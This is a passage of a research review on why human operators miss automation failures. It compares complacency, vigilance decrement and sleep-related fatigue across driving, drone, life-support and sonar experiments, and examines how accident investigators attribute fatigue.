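
In two of these tasks, students checked images with help from automation. In the easier one, they counted green diamonds among other shapes. In the harder one, they judged whether the automation had correctly marked enemy tanks, which looked much like friendly ones. The automation recommended an answer each time, and the student either accepted it or chose another. The recommendations were right 60% of the time for some students and 86.7% of the time for others.

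On the harder task, students with the less reliable automation kept up their accuracy for the first 45 minutes. Their accuracy then declined for an hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. At its lowest, just before the recovery, it was 1.99 standard deviations below its level in the first 15 minutes. With the more reliable automation, the decline was shorter and its largest effect size was 1.02. Accuracy on the easier task was unstable in the first hour but held up better in the second.

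This decline came much later than in most vigilance experiments. Switching between tasks may have delayed it. The recovery at the end probably came from renewed effort, since the students could follow the drones' progress on a map and see that the session was nearly over. If their attention had simply run out, they should not have been able to recover it so quickly without a rest.

Dependence, the share of recommendations that students accepted, also fell on the harder task, especially with the less reliable automation. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people become complacent as a watch goes on, because dependence is a poor measure of how carefully someone is checking. If the automation is right 86.7% of the time, a student who judges every image correctly accepts 86.7% of its recommendations. A student who never looks at the images accepts 100% by always agreeing, or about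 50% by choosing at random between two answers.

On a task with two possible answers, two formulas show the difference. Here r is the automation's reliability, a is the share of correct recommendations that the person accepts, and b is the share of wrong ones that the person accepts:

dependence = r × a + (1 − r) × b

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b)

The numbers in this table are invented, with reliability at 60%.

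| Invented case | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Dependence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 30% | 66% | 82% |
| Late, rejects more good advice | 70% | 30% | 54% | 70% |
| Late, catches every error | 90% | 0% | 54% | 94% |

Dependence falls to 54% in both late cases, although one person has become less accurate by rejecting good advice and the other has become excellent at catching errors. The drone students were more like the first person. For much of the second hour, they accepted fewer recommendations and their accuracy was below its starting level. The researchers suggested that assessing the automation's advice was itself a task, and that tired students ignored it to save effort.

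Complacency would show up most clearly in b, as a growing tendency to let the automation's errors through. That trend would not prove complacency, though, because a student could study the tanks carefully and still accept a wrong answer. The researchers would also have needed a record of where the students looked. And without a group that did the task by hand, the experiment cannot show whether automation made the decline better or worse.

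After 45 minutes, students also left more images unanswered, at similar rates with both kinds of automation. If complacency were the cause, they should have left more unanswered with the more reliable system.

### Does reliable automation make the mind wander?

People who expect no failures might let their minds wander as well as turn to other work. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested whether more reliable automation increases mind wandering. Sixteen people supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles, in two 50-minute sessions on separate days. In one session the autopilot chose a route into another obstacle on 27 of 67 occasions, and in the other it did so on five. About every two minutes, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else.

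Mind wandering (thoughts unrelated to the task) increased from about 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. The autopilot's reliability made no significant difference to how often it occurred or how it increased. People noticed the difference in reliability, rating their trust at 3.8 out of 5 for the more reliable autopilot and 2.9 for the less reliable one, but trust did not predict mind wandering either.

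This suggests that mind wandering is linked to time on task rather than to complacency. The test was not strong, though. Three of the better autopilot's five errors came in the last ten minutes, when mind wandering was most common, so people had new reasons to doubt the autopilot. Complacency may also take longer than 50 minutes to develop, as Gouraud and colleagues acknowledge. Finally, people had no other task, and earlier experiments had found little sign of complacency under that condition.

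The detection figures fit that pattern. People caught about 87% of the errors in the session with 27 and 92% in the session with five, so they did no worse with the more reliable autopilot. The paper appears to have swapped the labels for the two sessions here, since it reports about 23 detected errors in the session that had only five. An orange circle appeared around an obstacle when a collision was imminent, which would have helped even someone whose mind had wandered.

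When people's minds wandered, they rated the task as less demanding and their pupils were smaller. If their thoughts had nothing to do with the task, they also blinked more often. The control-room operator could therefore find the night easy because they were taking in little of what the gauges showed.

### Eye movements during long waits and long sessions

Mind wandering increased with time on task in that experiment. Ficarella and colleagues tried to separate disengagement from time on task by varying the wait between the autopilot's actions throughout their 90-minute session. Long waits occurred both early and late, so an effect of waiting would not simply be an effect of time on task.

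The researchers made short waits the most common, choosing the frequencies so that an action did not become more likely the longer people had waited. Otherwise, people might have responded faster after a long wait because they knew that something was about to happen. People responded roughly a quarter of a second more slowly after the longest waits than after the shortest.

The researchers analysed what people's eyes were doing in the four seconds before each action, when the readings on the display were drifting only slightly.

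| Eye measure | After a longer wait | Later in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid eye movements between points | Fewer | No clear change |
| Pauses on one point (fixations) | Fewer and longer | Shorter, with no clear change in number |
| Blinks | Slightly fewer | More frequent and longer |
| Eyelids | No clear change | Narrower, but uncertain |

Fixations became longer with waiting and shorter with time on task, which is the clearest contrast between the two. A single process that grew stronger in both situations would not easily produce opposite changes. The eyelid result became uncertain when the researchers allowed for differences in how much each person changed over the session.

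The eye measures suggested declining alertness, but performance did not clearly get worse. Accuracy averaged 90% and did not change credibly over the session, and if anything people responded slightly faster in the later blocks. A break halfway through may have helped people maintain their performance. The researchers also excluded trials in which people gave no response, about a tenth of the total. Some of those were probably lapses, so excluding them may have hidden part of any decline in performance.

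The eye measures also could not reliably predict slow responses. A classifier trained on them to sort upcoming responses into fast and slow was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it would be too inaccurate to use for an alarm in a control room.

The experiment cannot identify complacency directly, because every participant supervised the same autopilot and judged each of its actions. Waiting longer for something to do is different from learning that a system rarely fails. To test complacency, the researchers would have to keep the waits the same, vary how often the autopilot was right, and probably add a competing task. If people then looked at the display less under the more reliable autopilot, the waits could not explain the difference.

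### Partly automated driving

In a partly automated car, the system steers and controls the speed, while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system cannot handle a situation. On a motorway, the driver may supervise the system for a long time with little to do, so several causes of poor monitoring are present at once.

Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, separated the effects of automation from those of time on task by using short drives in a mixed order. Twenty people each made six simulated drives of five to six minutes, three by hand and three with partial automation. During each drive they pressed a button when they heard a high tone among lower ones, while electrodes recorded the brain's response. The researchers measured the P3, a change in voltage that occurs about a third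 of a second after a tone and is usually larger when a person gives the sound more attention.

The P3, a brain response to the tones, was smaller during automated driving. This difference appeared within minutes, too soon for time on task to explain it. The P3 also shrank from the early drives to the later ones, so time on task had an effect too. But the tones measured attention to a side task rather than to the road, so a smaller P3 doesn't show that a driver would have missed an automation failure.

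In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people supervise a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards on the road. Detection fell steeply and responses slowed as the drive went on. Drivers also reported high workload and stress, so the researchers suspected that monitoring the car was too demanding rather than too dull.

Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up in which they tested this with 60 licensed drivers. The car drove along a foggy road, passing vehicles that had stopped at junctions, and the driver had to press a button whenever one stuck out into the lane. A stopped vehicle appeared every two seconds for some drivers and every four seconds for others, and was visible for a third of a second. The vehicles appeared on a predictable side of the road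 for half the drivers and on a random side for the rest.

Drivers detected fewer hazards when vehicles came faster or appeared on an unpredictable side. Detection also fell over time, mostly between the first and second ten minutes. The researchers concluded that overload caused this decrement. The theory that attention runs out predicts a steeper decline in the harder conditions, but the decline was not significantly steeper there. The results show that a harder monitoring task produces more misses, but not why misses increase with time.

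False alarms fell as well, so some of the decline probably came from a stricter response criterion. Hazards made up 10% of the vehicles in the practice drive but only about 5% in the main one, so drivers had good reason to expect and report fewer. Measured sensitivity also declined, though lapses could account for that.

Patricia DeLucia, one of the researchers, suggested complacency as another possible cause, according to Rice University. The experiment offers little support for this, because the car could not detect the stopped vehicles and finding them was the driver's job from the start. Drivers never saw the car detect these vehicles, so they had no record of success that could have taught them to rely on it for this task.

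### Too much to do, or too little?

Other driving studies suggest that automation can leave drivers underloaded. *Underload on the Road* reports that people usually rate their workload as lower after partly automated driving than after driving by hand. It also describes an experiment with 184 people in which task engagement fell more when drivers used automation. In *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, from the same line of research, drivers became progressively less vigilant on a simulated motorway, according to Solís-Marcos and colleagues.

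The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to, because the drivers had very different jobs. In the follow-up by Greenlee and colleagues, drivers had to judge 15 or 30 vehicles a minute. *Underload on the Road* cites an analysis of an automated car on real roads that needed its driver to act only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour. Overload is a reasonable explanation for drivers who must inspect a vehicle every few seconds, but it is harder to apply to someone on a quiet motorway.

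Cabrall and colleagues (2016) compared driving experiments with classic vigilance research and found that the tasks had little in common. Simulator studies also differed from road studies in their instructions and conditions. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the vigilance decrement known from laboratory studies explains why a driver missed a hazard.

A second task should worsen the vigilance decrement if drivers are overloaded and reduce it if they are underloaded, so adding one should help to distinguish the two explanations. Mishler and Chen (2023) tested this in *Boring But Demanding*, where 117 people watched a 45-minute driving video and reported hazardous vehicles. One group had an extra task related to driving, another had an unrelated extra task, and a control group had none.

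Only the unrelated task reduced the decrement. This doesn't fit a simple overload account, since extra work should not have helped, or a simple underload account, since the driving-related task also gave people more to do. Mishler and Chen concluded that both depletion and disengagement contribute. The unrelated task may instead have worked as a break from looking for hazards, and they suggest using such tasks for occasional breaks. On a real road, the same task could take the driver's eyes off the road when the car was about to fail.

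Physiological measurements have not yet settled the matter. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, published in October 2026, cites heart and breathing measurements that support underload during a sustained-attention task. It also reports that current methods of monitoring controllers do not reliably distinguish those with too little to do from those with too much.

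### Comparing automated with manual driving

The first two experiments by Greenlee and colleagues had no manual baseline, so they could not show whether automation made the decrement worse. The researchers later compared automated and manual driving in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (2024), whose title states the main finding.

Biondi, Jajo and colleagues (2023) found a similar difference on real roads with four partly automated systems. Drivers' response times on a detection task worsened more over time with automation than in manual driving. The steeper decline is therefore less likely to be only an effect of using a simulator, but the study doesn't show whether passive fatigue or complacency is responsible.

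The choice of manual comparison can also affect whether automation appears to increase fatigue, as *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (2023) found in a study of partly automated cars on real roads. With a stronger control condition, the data suggested less fatigue from automation than some earlier research had implied. A video of a driver asleep in an automated car cannot show whether the same driver would have fallen asleep while steering.

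Newer experiments have not settled why monitoring gets worse. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports a study at Macquarie University in Australia in which drivers using automation recognised hazards more slowly than those driving by hand. They also overestimated their situational awareness and their readiness to respond. This supports the finding that automation can impair hazard detection, but slower recognition alone does not distinguish complacency from passive fatigue.

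*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, published in October 2025, describes two experiments in which people followed a target in a driving-based task for about 12 minutes while responding to some signals and ignoring others. When the decrement began depended on what the researchers measured, particularly when signals came quickly. They interpreted the results as support for a combination of the overload, underload and opportunity cost explanations. Sessions this short cannot show what a driver learns from months of reliable automation.

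To see how experience with a system changes drivers' behaviour, researchers have to follow the same drivers over time. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Gershon, Haus and colleagues (2025) observed 14 people during their first month with Tesla's Autopilot, a partly automated driving system. The drivers learned the sequence of warnings that the car gave when they stopped paying attention, and discovered periods in which they could do other things before it intervened. Because this behaviour developed with experience of the system, it looks more like complacency than a vigilance decrement. But part of what the drivers learned was how the warnings worked, which is different from learning that the car rarely fails.

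## Experiments with tired operators

The operator at the chemical plant was short of sleep and was supervising a reliable controller. Fatigue might change how closely a person supervises automation, and there are two opposing predictions about how. The effort-saving prediction is that tired people check the machine less and leave more to it, because checking takes effort. The compensation prediction is that tired people check more, because they know they are more likely to make mistakes.

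Earlier research gave each prediction some support. In 1998 Robert Hockey and colleagues studied people managing faults in a simulated process after a night without sleep. They kept up their performance on the main task, but they worked harder, gathered information in less demanding ways and did worse on side tasks. Hockey proposed that people under strain protect their most important goals at the expense of the rest, but it is unclear from this whether they would protect checking or sacrifice it. Other studies found that people took fewer risks after going without sleep for up to 36 hours, which suggests they might check more.

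### Checking a diagnosis after a night awake

*Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, cites a 2009 report by Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch that tired operators sampled more information. In 2011 the same Berlin group published an experiment that measured this sampling in detail.

Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system that normally ran itself. When something broke, such as a valve, a master alarm came on. The student had to identify the cause, order the right repair, and then control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. As side tasks, the students recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

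An automated aid gave all the students a diagnosis of the faults. For half the students, it also offered to carry out all the necessary steps, and did so if the student agreed.

The simulation hid the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis until the student clicked on them, then showed each for ten seconds. The researchers could so record what share of the necessary readings a student opened before ordering a repair. This gave them a clear standard for complacency, because a student who opened every necessary reading had checked the diagnosis completely.

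Each student did one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 to 8 a.m., after getting up at eight the previous morning. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, with the aid available only in the middle three. The researchers warned students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check it. The aid diagnosed 36 faults correctly over the two sessions before giving a single wrong diagnosis near the end of the second.

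| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Average response time on the PVT | 293 ms | 309 ms |
| Time before ordering a repair, with the aid | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Necessary readings opened, with the aid | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

These results support the idea that the students compensated for their tiredness. They might have taken three seconds longer at night only because they were tired and worked more slowly, but slowness can't explain why they opened more of the readings. The type of aid made no difference to how much they checked.

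Checking also explains why some students followed the wrong diagnosis during the day. The seven who followed it had opened about 76% of the necessary readings while using the aid, compared with 95% for the nine who didn't. The seven also checked less as the session went on. When the wrong diagnosis came, they opened 62% of the readings they needed, while the other nine opened all of them. This is the pattern expected from complacency, and it occurred in students who were alert.

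The evidence for a difference in errors is weaker than the evidence for a difference in checking. An exact test comparing 7 of 16 rested students with 1 of 16 tired students gives a p-value of about 0.04. If one more tired student had followed the wrong diagnosis, the p-value would have been about 0.11. Each student also saw the wrong diagnosis only once, in the second session. Those who saw it at night had first used the aid when rested, and those who saw it by day had first used it when tired, which could have affected the result. The checking figures are more reliable because they compare the same students by day and by night.

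Students diagnosed 92% of faults correctly in the first block, without the aid, over 98% with the aid, and 96% in the last block, again without it. Lack of sleep made no clear difference to their accuracy, but it did affect their speed. Tired students whose aid also carried out repairs worked as fast as they had by day, but when they lost the aid in the last block, they had much more trouble at night than by day. Students whose aid only diagnosed faults were slower at night when they first received it, but they improved and had no extra trouble when it was gone.

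Later studies have not settled whether fatigue makes it harder for people to take over from automation. Griffiths and colleagues found that, with a high degree of automation, some people took over faster when they were more fatigued than usual. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* did not replicate this and found no effect of fatigue. More engaged people did take over faster, perhaps because they had been following the automation more closely.

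The extra checking had drawbacks for the tired students in Berlin, who reported more effort and responded to the icon more slowly as the night went on. The researchers suggested that checking might also have helped the students stay awake, in which case people might do it only when they have little else to do.

The experiment is a poor match for the control room because the master alarm alerted students to a fault and prompted them to check. The plant operator had no alarm, so a lapse caused by lack of sleep could have been enough to make the operator miss the pressure reading, even if willing to check.

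### At five in the morning

Clegg and colleagues used the same simulation to find out whether the time of day has a similar effect on people who have not stayed up all night. They tested 49 students at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. The aid diagnosed faults correctly in the first two blocks, gave a wrong diagnosis in the third and was unavailable in the fourth.

The early group checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the late group. The difference was clearest in the block with the wrong diagnosis, before the fault occurred (effect size 0.67). After the aid had been wrong once, the groups checked at similar rates. Only the early group took more steps to verify the wrong diagnosis than to verify an earlier correct one, but this interaction between group and diagnosis fell just short of statistical significance.

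The study therefore supports the Berlin finding that tired people check more, but the extra checking didn't improve the outcome. Of the repairs students ordered, about 89% were correct when the aid was right, 17% when it was wrong and 66% when it was unavailable. Time of day made no significant difference to these figures, or to how long the oxygen or nitrogen stayed out of range.

Training may explain why checking helped in Berlin and not here. The Berlin students had a four-hour practice session and then had to pass a test, whereas these students had 30 to 40 minutes of instruction and five minutes of practice. They may have opened the right readings without understanding that the readings contradicted the aid. Accuracy was also as low as 17%, which left the 5 p.m. group little room to do worse.

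In their other session, the students did four tasks at once without an aid to diagnose faults. They detected a red warning light 85% of the time at 5 p.m. and 64% of the time at 5 a.m., and this drop appeared only when the tracking task was difficult. People generally give the light the lowest priority of the four tasks. The students therefore checked more in the early morning when checking was part of their main job, but missed more low-priority signals. At the plant, how well the operator monitored the gauges at night could depend largely on whether the operator saw them or the maintenance log as the main work.

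A 5 a.m. start also produces only mild fatigue. An earlier meta-analysis by several of the same researchers found that sleep deprivation impaired performance about three times as much during the body clock's night as during its day, and that it impaired complex tasks less than simple reaction and vigilance tasks.

### Accepting advice when tired

Fatigue may affect whether people accept advice as well as how closely they check it. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) measured acceptance in 36 trained military personnel who stayed awake for about 24 hours. The participants searched sonar images of the sea floor for certain objects. In three of the four sessions, an automated aid circled possible targets, and the participants accepted or rejected each one. The aid missed some targets and circled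 some wrong objects, at the same rate throughout.

| | Rested, with the aid | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Correct cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Main targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Trust in the aid, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Time to finish the search | 103 minutes | 84 minutes | 73 minutes |

Tired personnel trusted the aid less but kept using it in much the same way. The evidence for unchanged use is uneven. The data favoured no change by almost ten to one for rejecting correct cues, but were inconclusive for accepting wrong cues, which is closer to complacency. The count of targets found also combines those the aid had circled with those it had missed, so it doesn't show whether tired people searched the uncircled areas less carefully.

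The study also doesn't show that the aid protected people from the effects of fatigue, because nobody searched without it when tired. Smith and colleagues had previously found that trained personnel also kept up their performance through a similar night without an aid. The rested session always came first, so practice could have made the later searches faster, and repeated use of an imperfect aid could have caused some of the fall in trust.

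By the last session, people had become more confident in their false alarms, while their confidence in correct detections had not changed. This fits poorly with the compensation prediction, because someone who can't tell when they are wrong has less reason to check again.

Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, found that tired people gave advice more weight. They asked 96 students to estimate flight distances between European cities. After each estimate, a student saw what an adviser had guessed and could revise the answer. The researchers measured how far the student moved towards the advice:

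weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

For example, a student who first says 600 km, hears 800 km and settles on 700 km has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

Students who had been awake for 24 hours gave advice an average weight of 43%, compared with 34% for rested students. Most of the difference came from the weaker of two advisers, whose estimates were off by 55% on average. Tired students gave this adviser's advice a weight of 34%, and rested students gave it 22%. The better adviser's estimates were off by 16%. Tired students gave that advice a weight of 53% and rested students 47%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

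This result seems opposite to the Berlin one, possibly because the students had no way to check a distance. They could only choose between their own guess and someone else's, and the tired students' first guesses were slightly worse. Tired people may check advice when possible and otherwise rely on it. The advice was also presented as coming from people, and tired people might treat a machine's advice differently.

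Monotonous work may have a different effect on acceptance. The students who supervised drones for two hours accepted fewer recommendations as time went on, although they had not stayed up all night.

### Choosing to switch automation on

Neubauer and colleagues (2012) let some drivers choose whether to use automation during a 35-minute simulated drive, while others had to drive by hand. Drivers with the option could switch on full automation for five minutes at a time, according to Matthews in *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*. Having the option did not protect them from fatigue.

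According to the published abstract of Neubauer's experiment, drivers who were tired before they set off were more likely to use the automation. Matthews's slides link greater use to higher engagement, but the abstract is the more reliable source. If the abstract is right, tired drivers chose automation to save effort, even though tired students in Berlin put more effort into checking theirs. The experiment doesn't show whether drivers watched the road less once the automation was on.

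The 44 drivers who used automation became more distressed than the 49 who did not, and Matthews asks whether this could be a vicious circle. However, the drivers chose whether to use automation, so those more prone to distress may have been more likely to switch it on.

There is better evidence that supervising automation makes people sleepier. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people on their usual sleep schedules felt sleepier, fell asleep involuntarily more often, reacted more slowly and had more failures of attention when supervising an autonomous car than when driving manually. NASA, whose researchers ran the study, reports that the passive role makes people more susceptible to sleepiness, especially when they are short of sleep. A tired driver who switches on automation to save effort may therefore become less able to supervise it.

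Automation can also relieve fatigue. In an experiment described in Texas A&M's *Combating Fatigue With Autonomy* (2021), people spent an hour on a difficult memory task and then polished metal with the help of a robot. Mental fatigue slowed them down without making them less accurate. More help from the robot improved their performance and let them recover, but reduced their situational awareness. They were tired from hard mental work, not from monotony, so having less to do gave them a rest.

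### When fatigue and complacency move in opposite directions

Fatigue can make a person more willing to check and less able to notice what the check shows. Suppose L is the share of automation failures that a person misses because of lapses, and k is the share of the remaining failures that the person checks properly. Then:

share of failures caught = (1 − L) × k

The numbers in this table are invented.

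| Invented case | Lost to lapses (L) | Checked properly (k) | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 2% | 70% | 69% |
| Tired, checks more | 20% | 90% | 72% |
| Tired, checks as before | 20% | 70% | 56% |
| Tired, checks less | 20% | 50% | 40% |

In the second row, fatigue has increased and complacency has decreased, and the two changes almost cancel out. A researcher who recorded only the share of failures caught might conclude that lack of sleep had no effect. In the last row, both have increased and the person misses most of the failures.

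Gould, Hirvonen and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of 60 hours of total sleep deprivation on two methods*, found signs of both compensation and greater sleepiness in the same people. Five navigators sailed simulated high-speed ships while staying awake for up to 60 hours, using either paper charts or an electronic chart system. When sleepy, they slowed down more with the electronic system than with paper charts, which would have given them more time to react. They also had more microsleeps with the electronic system, possibly because it left them less alert. Their navigation hardly suffered, but a study of five people can't show how often caution makes up for microsleeps.

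Fatigue and complacency are more likely to reinforce each other when people don't realise how impaired they are. The Berlin students had been up all night and knew they were sleepy, but in the two-week experiment by Van Dongen and colleagues, people's performance kept getting worse after their ratings of sleepiness had levelled off. An operator on a fourth night shift might similarly be too impaired to supervise well but not worried enough to check more.

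Competing work could have the same effect, because a tired operator with a log to finish has to neglect something. But it can also keep people alert. In one driving study in Matthews's slides, answering text messages made drivers respond faster to an emergency after a period of automation but slower after ordinary driving.

The direct evidence comes from only three of these experiments, with 117 participants in total, which measured how tired people checked an automated aid or decided whether to accept its advice. Two of the three included a wrong diagnosis, which about 40 tired people in total faced once each. Mass General Brigham's sleep-deprivation trial, *Quantifying and Developing Countermeasures for the Effect of Fatigue-Related Stressors*, examined how people used and trusted automation while supervising robots. It enrolled 22 people and is complete, but its registry entry gives no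 results. None of the three experiments tested people after several nights of short sleep, with automation that had worked for months and then failed without an alarm.

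## Why investigations and incident databases confuse the three causes

The Berlin experimenters knew when each student had got up and which readings the student had opened before ordering a repair, but accident investigators seldom have both facts about an operator. They work backwards from a missed signal, and the cause they name depends partly on which records survive, what they ask the operator and how their organisation defines its terms.

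### Overlapping definitions

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary incident reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. According to Prinzel's *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (2002), Charles Billings and colleagues defined complacency in the 1976 ASRS coding manual as self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance", based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state.

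That definition combines a feeling, a belief and a failure to watch. If a pilot reports missing a wrong altitude late in a long cruise, the coder can see the failure to watch but has to guess the feeling and the belief. The belief does little to identify the cause, since nearly everyone who misses a fault thinks at the time that all is well. The definition also doesn't require the coder to find out how often the pilot checked the altitude, how long they had been watching or how much they had slept. A vigilance decrement or the effects of a sleepless night could therefore be recorded as complacency.

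Other researchers drew the boundaries differently. In 1981 Earl Wiener described complacency as a psychological state of low suspicion, which leaves out monitoring. In 1992 Alan Pope and Edward Bogart introduced the term "hazardous states of awareness" for experiences such as daydreaming, drifting off from boredom and fixing attention on one thing. Prinzel counted complacency among these states. He concluded that researchers agreed complacency was a serious problem but had little consensus on what it was or how to measure it.

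Accident reports use the word "complacency" even more loosely. In a 2012 conference paper, partly reproduced in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Gemma Innes-Jones listed the symptoms that reports attribute to it, including ignoring warning signs, overconfidence, neglecting safety procedures and accepting lower standards.

Fatigue also has no single agreed definition (Morris, 2018), and research suggests that it has at least five dimensions, including mental and physical fatigue.

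Investigators can also read disregard of warning signs as evidence of fatigue. *How shift scheduling practices contribute to fatigue amongst freight rail operating employees* (Rudin-Brown, Harris and Rosberg, 2017) describes a train that derailed at Carlstadt, Ontario, in 2003. The crew had keyed in the wrong radio channel, did not notice that the spoken report from an automatic trackside detector was missing, and missed the detector's alarm. Canadian investigators judged three of the crew's errors consistent with fatigue, citing reduced vigilance and disregard of warning signs among their examples. Someone using Innes-Jones's list could have called the same behaviour complacency, especially as the crew had already passed two detectors without an alarm.

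The sleep history is inconclusive. Time awake before the derailment was less than four hours if counted from the end of a 90-minute nap, but almost 18 hours if counted from the last main sleep.

### Misses without the catches

The three causes also arise in the same working conditions. Reliable automation leaves people with little to do for long stretches, and a plant or railway that runs around the clock needs some of them to monitor it at night. An investigator with only one accident to study can't test how the operator would have performed without the automation or when rested.

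An incident database covers more accidents than a single investigation, but it mostly records faults that operators missed. People seldom have a reason to report the faults they caught, and without those an analyst can't tell whether short sleep made misses more likely. Suppose a database holds 100 missed faults, 60 of them from shifts when the operator had slept less than six hours. If 60% of all faults, caught or missed, occurred on such shifts, tired operators missed the same share as rested ones. If only 30% did, the same 100 reports would mean that tired operators missed faults at 3.5 times the rate of rested ones.

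The evidence for complacency has the same gap. An investigation may find that most operators who missed a fault had not looked at the gauge for ten minutes. That finding means little if most operators who caught a fault had also gone ten minutes between looks.

Hindsight also biases investigations. Dekker (2002) warns that investigators easily judge events from the outside, when the outcome seems inevitable and the mistakes obvious. This probably inflates findings of complacency more than findings of fatigue or vigilance decrement. The outcome doesn't change how long an operator had slept or been on watch. But complacency is judged against how much checking the situation called for, and after an accident almost any amount can look too small. At the plant, the investigator knows that the cooling line needed watching that night, while the operator had eleven months of normal readings to go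 on.

### The two-step test for fatigue

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Methodology for Investigating Operator Fatigue in a Transportation Accident* (2006) requires two findings before investigators conclude that fatigue contributed to an accident. The operator must have been susceptible to fatigue, because of short or broken sleep, time of day, long wakefulness or a medical condition, and the operator's performance, behaviour or appearance must have been consistent with fatigue. If investigators establish only susceptibility, the report can discuss it as a safety issue but not list it as a cause of the accident.

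Investigators reconstruct at least 72 hours of an operator's sleep and waking to establish whether the operator was susceptible to fatigue. They interview the operator and family members, then check the answers against receipts, phone records, work schedules and alarm clock settings. They also examine the operator's performance for skipped tasks, delayed responses, erratic steering or speed, poor decisions, and concentration on one task while neglecting more important information.

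Canadian investigators follow a similar procedure with a third step, as Fox, then chair of the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB), explained in *Fatigue in Transportation Forum* (2018). They ask whether fatigue was present, whether it affected performance, and whether the organisation had managed the risk adequately. From the early 1990s to mid-2022, the TSB made findings or issued safety messages about sleep-related fatigue in 99 occurrences.

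A version for pipeline controllers, whose work resembles the plant operator's, adds numbers. Miller (2011), in *Investigating the Possible Contribution of Fatigue to Pipeline Mishaps*, treats each of these as a sign that fatigue was present:

- less than about 21 hours of good sleep in the previous 72
- less than about 6 hours of good sleep in the previous 24
- more than 16 hours awake
- a mishap between about 2 and 6 a.m. or about 1 and 3 p.m.

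Sleep disorders, recent travel across time zones and a recent change to or from night shifts also count as signs of fatigue. One such sign, together with performance consistent with fatigue, gives a "reasonable probability" that fatigue was a cause or contributing factor.

The plant operator easily meets the criteria for fatigue. The operator slept four hours before each shift, for a total of 12 hours in 72, and responded twelve minutes late to a fault that occurred at 4:40 a.m. The operator may also count as having been awake for days, because Miller measures wakefulness from the last sleep of at least six hours.

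A much weaker case would also pass. If a well-rested operator on a day shift overlooks a gauge at 1:30 p.m., the time of day satisfies the susceptibility requirement and the late response satisfies the performance requirement. Miller's two daily windows cover six hours, a quarter of the day. The American board puts the afternoon low at about 3 to 5 p.m., so the same mistake could fall inside the window under one method and outside it under the other. The agencies also differ on wakefulness. Fox wrote that almost all aspects of performance begin to decline after 22 hours awake, or sooner on a night shift, while Miller's figure is 16 hours.

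A deeper weakness of the performance requirement is that most of its signs would also fit complacency. An operator who trusts the controller will respond late, skip checks and concentrate on the maintenance log. "Inaction or inattention" is also one of the American screening questions that can start a fatigue investigation, so investigators can open an inquiry because an operator missed a gauge, then use the same lapse as part of the evidence for fatigue.

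Probability theory can express how little such a sign contributes. For an investigator choosing between fatigue and complacency:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(sign | fatigue) / P(sign | complacency)

P(sign | fatigue) is the probability of seeing the sign if fatigue caused the miss. In an invented case, the operator's sleep history makes fatigue twice as likely as complacency, so the odds are 2 to 1. If 60% of misses from either cause involve a late response, the ratio for a late response is 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 1. If a camera shows the operator's eyes closed for several seconds, which happens in 30% of misses from fatigue and 2% of misses from complacency, the ratio is 15 and the odds rise to 30 to 1. The formula treats the two causes as mutually exclusive, although both can contribute to one miss. It still shows why investigators should give little weight to performance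 that is merely consistent with fatigue.

A 2016 derailment in a Calgary rail yard showed that even an imperfect test is much better than none. The railway investigated internally and blamed improper use of the throttle. It recorded that the engineer had been fit and well rested and had forgotten an operating restriction. The TSB reconstructed the engineer's sleep and found that the engineer had been awake for at least 23 hours, after two weeks of poor sleep. It concluded that fatigue had probably limited the engineer's working memory and vigilance. According to Fox, the engineer had not felt fit for work but feared discipline for refusing the shift. That fear may also explain why the engineer gave the employer a different account.

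Differences like this affect statistics as well as individual reports. Estimates of how many transport accidents involve fatigue vary greatly, and *A Method for Applying Fatigue Science to Accident Investigation* (2015) attributes much of the variation to the methods used to investigate and document causes. In Canada, freight train crew fatigue featured in about 20% of the rail investigations in which human factors in the crew's work were a primary cause. But Rudin-Brown and colleagues point out that the TSB fully investigates only about 1% of the 1,200 to 1,400 rail occurrences reported to it each year. So the 20% can't be read as the share of all rail accidents that fatigue causes.

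### What a test for complacency would need

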